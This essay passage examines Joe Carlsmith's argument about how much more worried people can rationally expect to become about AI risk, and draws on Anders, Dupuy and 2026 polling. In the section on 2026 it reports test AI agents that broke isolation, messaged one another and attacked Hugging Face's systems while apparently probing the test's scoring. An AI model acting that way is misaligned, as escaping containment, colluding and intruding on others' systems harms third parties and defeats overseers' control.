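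Carlsmith credits Grace with an example of how someone can expect to become more worried about a danger. A passenger in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill her, so she puts her chance of dying at 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will say so. She expects to see no sign, and her estimate will then rise to 10%, although she will still expect to live. In the same way, someone who thinks powerful AI will probably arrive, and will probably be safe, should expect to grow a little more worried as it approaches.

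But the rule limits how much more worried she can expect to become. An estimate has at most a one-in-two chance of ever doubling and at most a one-in-ten chance of ever growing tenfold. If her estimate is now 10%, she can give at most a one-in-three chance that it will ever reach 30%.

This limit is severe for very low estimates. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk from AI at 0.00002%, or one in five million, though he later called even that too high and doubts that such estimates make much sense. Someone who holds that estimate should see at most a 1 in 50,000 chance that evidence will ever raise it to 1%. The limit also applies to pessimists, so anyone who is 99.99% sure of doom should see at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

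Carlsmith found a mismatch between his own probability estimates and the fear he expected to feel. In his 2021 report, he estimated a 65% chance that the relevant AI systems would exist by 2070, and a 5% chance of catastrophe. Together these imply a chance of about 8% once the systems exist (5 ÷ 65). But when he imagined facing machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% chance would suggest.

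### Should anyone trust their future fear?

The rule assumes that a person will respond correctly to the evidence. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that rational people should defer to the opinions they expect to hold later. David Christensen replied in 1991 by imagining a drug that convinces anyone who takes it that they can fly. Someone about to take the drug shouldn't already believe they can fly. Carlsmith gives the example of a nervous flyer who knows that a crash will seem much more likely to her once she is on the plane. She would be foolish to adopt that estimate before boarding.

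The person at 10% may predict that worrying test results will push her to 30%, but think that the evidence will justify only 12% and that alarming videos and frightened friends will cause the rest of the rise. If reassuring results would justify 2%, her 10% is consistent after all. Whether Carlsmith's argument gives her reason to raise her estimate now therefore depends on how much of the rise the evidence would justify, and she can't calculate that from her estimates alone. The imagination experiments give her some reason to distrust the rise, because they raised people's estimates without giving them any new information.

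Carlsmith agrees that this is a judgement call. He generally trusts his later self, who will have seen what the AI systems do. He also thinks people can properly understand some things only from close up. Carlsmith writes that he trusts the soldier on the ground to know what a casualty means, even though a journalist may have an accurate count of the casualties. Similarly, people who have always known that they will die may grasp it only when a doctor shows them the scans.

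These examples support conclusions about feeling better than conclusions about probability. The soldier knows better than the journalist how bad a casualty is, but not how many there will be. The patient does change her estimate of when she will die, but only because the scans are new evidence. Being close to a danger may well correct how much people care about it, and so what they are willing to do, without making them better at judging how likely it is.

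Carlsmith also argues that if people defer to their later selves when those selves are more afraid, they should do the same when those selves are less afraid. He notes that people often expect some achievement in AI to alarm them, then shrug when it happens because their everyday lives haven't changed. Their calm could be a correction to their earlier fear, or they could just be getting used to AI progress. But anyone who always sides with the more frightened self will end up with estimates of the danger that are too high.

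### Does feeling calm count as evidence?

A person's calm might reflect what she has learned from the many predictions of disaster that failed. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, and readers who were not alarmed were closer to the truth than he was. Someone who has heard many such warnings may have become hard to frighten without being able to say why. Carlsmith once treated his own calm as an important signal, and he still warns that people who tell others to ignore their gut feelings may be trying to get past useful defences.

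Feeling calm about a possible danger is evidence against it only to the extent that people are less likely to feel calm when a danger is real. Suppose people feel calm about 95% of the unfamiliar dangers that turn out to be harmless and about 90% of those that turn out to be real. Feeling calm should then lower a 10% estimate only to 9.5%. Most people feel calm even about their own deaths, which are certain. Carlsmith came to think that his feelings about AI were a similarly poor guide. For example, he had used Siri, Apple's voice assistant, but had never pictured himself talking to a much cleverer machine.

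Someone who doubts a warning because earlier predictions failed could list past warnings with similar evidence and expert support, and count how many came true. That base rate is more useful than a vague feeling of doubt. The list should include both Paul Ehrlich's failed prediction of mass famine and the American warning, which proved correct, that Russia would invade Ukraine. It can't include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

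The expected-evidence rule also applies to people who are already worried. Carlsmith recalls overhearing one of them say in 2018, roughly, that observations could justify concern but only theory could justify comfort. That can't be right, because if an alarming test result would raise someone's estimate of the danger, a reassuring one must lower it, even if only slightly.

Some estimates are too unsettled for the rule to be of much use. Carlsmith imagines a woman pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato. She says one in 10⁵⁰, then changes it to one in 10⁴⁰. By the rule, she should have been almost certain that she would never make such a change, but she had no real estimate to begin with. The public's estimates of extinction, which differed 750,000-fold between two ways of asking the question, may not be real estimates either.

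Carlsmith's worry about AI also varies from day to day. Even small swings like this are hard to justify when they keep recurring. If someone follows the rule, her estimate has at most a two-thirds chance of rising from 20% to 30%, and at most a seven-eighths chance of then falling back to 20%. The chance that it makes this round trip ten times is therefore under 0.5%. Someone whose estimate goes up and down every week is probably following her mood, and would do better to settle on an average.

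### Anders and Dupuy

Carlsmith wants people's feelings to catch up with their beliefs partly so that the beliefs become more accurate. The philosopher Günther Anders, who fled Nazi Germany and later campaigned against nuclear weapons, wanted this too, but for a different reason. In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of the Human", 1956), he argued that people can now make far more than they can imagine, which he called the Promethean gap. A bomber crew can kill 100,000 people, but nobody can picture or mourn that many. Anders thought people could stretch their imaginations with practice, and urged them to have the courage to be afraid.

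Like Fiske's comparison with cancer, Anders's complaint was about feeling. He did not claim that people underestimate the probability of nuclear war, and his complaint would still apply to someone whose estimate was perfect. It also does not depend on distance, since he thought people can't take in the bombing of Hiroshima either, although it has already happened. His explanation is closer to Slovic's psychic numbing than to construal level theory. Nobody has tested whether his exercises work.

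Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who built his philosophy around Bergson's memory of August 1914, thinks that more information won't help, because people do not believe what they already know. In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* ("For an Enlightened Catastrophism", 2002), he proposed that people treat the catastrophe as fated and act from that conviction to prevent it. He likes to retell a story by Anders in which Noah, tired of giving warnings that nobody heeds, dresses in mourning and tells his neighbours that he is grieving for people who will die tomorrow, including them. That evening a carpenter and a roofer come to help him build the ark, so that his story will become false.

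Dupuy accepts that his proposal is paradoxical, because if the neighbours survive, their deaths were not fated. He wants a picture of the future repellent and believable enough to make people prevent it, though he leaves some room for accident.

The main objection is that his method gives up honest probabilities, which people need to choose between dangers. Suppose a government can afford to halve the chance of only one of two equally deadly disasters. One has a 10% chance of happening and the other has a 1% chance. Halving the first would reduce the risk by five percentage points, compared with half a point for the second. Ministers who treated both disasters as certain would see no reason to prefer the first.

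Certainty also prevents learning, because by the expected-evidence rule no new evidence could lower an estimate of 100%. If the disaster doesn't come, perhaps because the warning worked, people may ignore the next warning.

Dupuy could answer that he is trying to make people act, not to forecast. His method would then resemble a premortem, which does little harm as long as nobody uses its assumption of failure when making a forecast.

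### What was new in 2026?

The events of 2026 allow a partial test of Carlsmith's argument, because worried researchers had long predicted one of them. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither company knew at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. METR reported in August that OpenAI had meant to keep the roughly 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

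How much anyone should have learned from the break-in depends on what they expected beforehand. Suppose that at the start of the year someone thought there was a 30% chance that developers can't reliably control powerful AI agents. She gave a break-in like this a 60% chance in 2026 if they can't, and a 20% chance if they can. The overall chance of a break-in was then 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20%, or 32%. After the break-in, her estimate that developers can't reliably control these agents should rise from 30% to 18 ÷ 32, or about 56%. If the year had passed without a break-in, it should have fallen to about 18%.

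If someone had thought a break-in was 95% likely whether or not developers can control their agents, news of one should not have changed her mind about whether they can, however frightening she found it.

METR's details gave anyone who had assumed that agents would stay isolated a reason to reconsider. The agents' interest in the scoring also made the attack look less like an attempt to gain power for its own sake. But a tenth article about the break-in could make it more vivid without adding any evidence.

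Other events of 2026 were warnings by people who work on AI. Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%, and employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Such warnings are evidence if the people giving them know something that outsiders don't. But in 2023 more than a third of surveyed researchers already gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similar loss of human power, so it was not surprising that one more held that view. Many signatures also don't amount to many independent judgements, because colleagues read the same arguments and talk to one another. The signatures and the resignation mainly showed that some insiders took their beliefs seriously enough to act on them.

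Carlsmith anticipated sceptics who say they will worry about AI once the experts do, and asked how unlikely they had thought it was that the experts would worry. Suppose someone would raise her probability of an AI catastrophe to 1% if a leading journal published the case for AI risk, and she thinks there is a 10% chance of that. Her probability should already be at least 0.1%, which is 10% of 1%.

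### What the polls show

Few pollsters asked the same question before and after July. In March, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that a growing number of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. When Quinnipiac asked again in September, 53% did, little changed from March. The break-in and the warnings that followed seem to have had little effect on this judgement. But people could become much more afraid of extinction without expecting AI to do more harm in their daily lives.

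The September poll also found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but there is no matching figure from March. Even after the break-in, only 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents harming humanity, while 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do so.

The Reuters/Ipsos poll that The Straits Times describes found that 39% of Americans in September thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. But both polls came after the break-in. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if the August poll was about the same size, chance alone could produce a difference of nearly four points.

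Polling over a longer period suggests that much of the change in opinion came earlier. According to Pew Research Center (2026), the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, as ChatGPT became widely known. In late June 2026, after three years of rapid progress, it was still 52%. This fits the pattern Carlsmith described, in which people react when they meet a new kind of system, not when they learn that better ones are coming. But Pew asked about feelings, so its results can't show whether anyone's probability estimate changed.

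In April 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov that they were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. YouGov (2025) found that this concern had risen since March 2025, well before the break-in. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

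Both groups lived through the same events, so new evidence alone doesn't easily explain why only liberals became more concerned. Perhaps the two groups followed different news or trusted different people. President Trump called the warnings a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In an October poll the article describes, 40% of Democrats but only 24% of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would lead to human extinction. YouGov's wording also mixes belief with feeling. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely might still say she is "very concerned" because it would be so terrible.

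Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken shortly before the break-in. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Since 25% expected extinction and did not name AI, only about 2% expected extinction and named it. That is about 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with about 5% of other voters who named AI. Rounding makes these figures rough, but expecting extinction seems to have made almost no difference to whether voters considered AI a top issue.

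LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* describes a September poll in which almost one in four British adults said warnings about AI had led them to use it less or stop using it. The poll relied on self-reports, and one person who gives up a chatbot does almost nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

Regulation might do more, and many people support it. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 86% of Americans backed independent safety standards for AI companies even if they slowed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. But agreeing with a pollster takes little effort, and this support may not lead to regulation, just as the nuclear freeze was popular but never became US policy.

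### Deciding in advance

People can act sensibly without feeling afraid. In the earlier example, a $500 barrier would halve a woman's 10% chance of a $100,000 flood. The barrier is worth buying if the chance of a flood without it is above 1%. Her estimate would have to be more than ten times too high for the purchase to be a mistake, so she has no reason to wait until she feels frightened or has a better estimate. If she also needs flood insurance, she can set the policy to renew automatically so that she stays covered after her memory of the last flood fades.

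Deciding in advance how to respond to evidence about AI is harder, but a written plan can help. The table shows one for someone who now gives an AI catastrophe a 10% chance.

| What happens by the end of 2027 | Chance | Her estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents attack another outside company, despite new safeguards | 25% | 20% |
| No such attack, and independent inspectors find that the safeguards work | 50% | 6% |
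| No such attack, but companies do not let inspectors in | 25% | 8% |

The average is 5% + 3% + 2%, or 10%, as the rule requires. If an attack comes and her estimate rises to 30%, she will know to ask whether she has learned something the plan left out or is simply frightened. If she already thinks an attack would justify an estimate of 30%, her estimate today should be 12.5%.

She can also write down what she would do in each case. Governments can do the same. A legislature could decide now, before anyone is panicking and before a company is pressing to release a product, that a second attack will lead to compulsory inspections.

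When something alarming happens, it helps to describe it in one dull sentence, such as "About 700 AI agents in a test attacked another company's computers." The event is probably evidence if that sentence would have changed someone's estimate of the danger a year earlier, but probably not if only the pictures or other people's reactions change it. Carlsmith applies the same idea to whether AI systems might be conscious. People can already predict that future systems will have charming human faces and argue for their own consciousness as well as any human could, so they should decide now how much that would prove.

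Carlsmith does not think everyone should try to make the danger feel vivid. He writes that dwelling on horrors doesn't help everyone, and that staying motivated and avoiding depression is a separate skill.

He also does not want people to defend an old estimate for the sake of consistency. He more than doubled his own 5% soon after publishing it, although by the rule he should have thought it less than 50% likely that he would ever do so. He wondered whether he had received enough new evidence to justify the change, and decided that he might have been wrong before. He says it is best then to say "oops" and adopt the better number.
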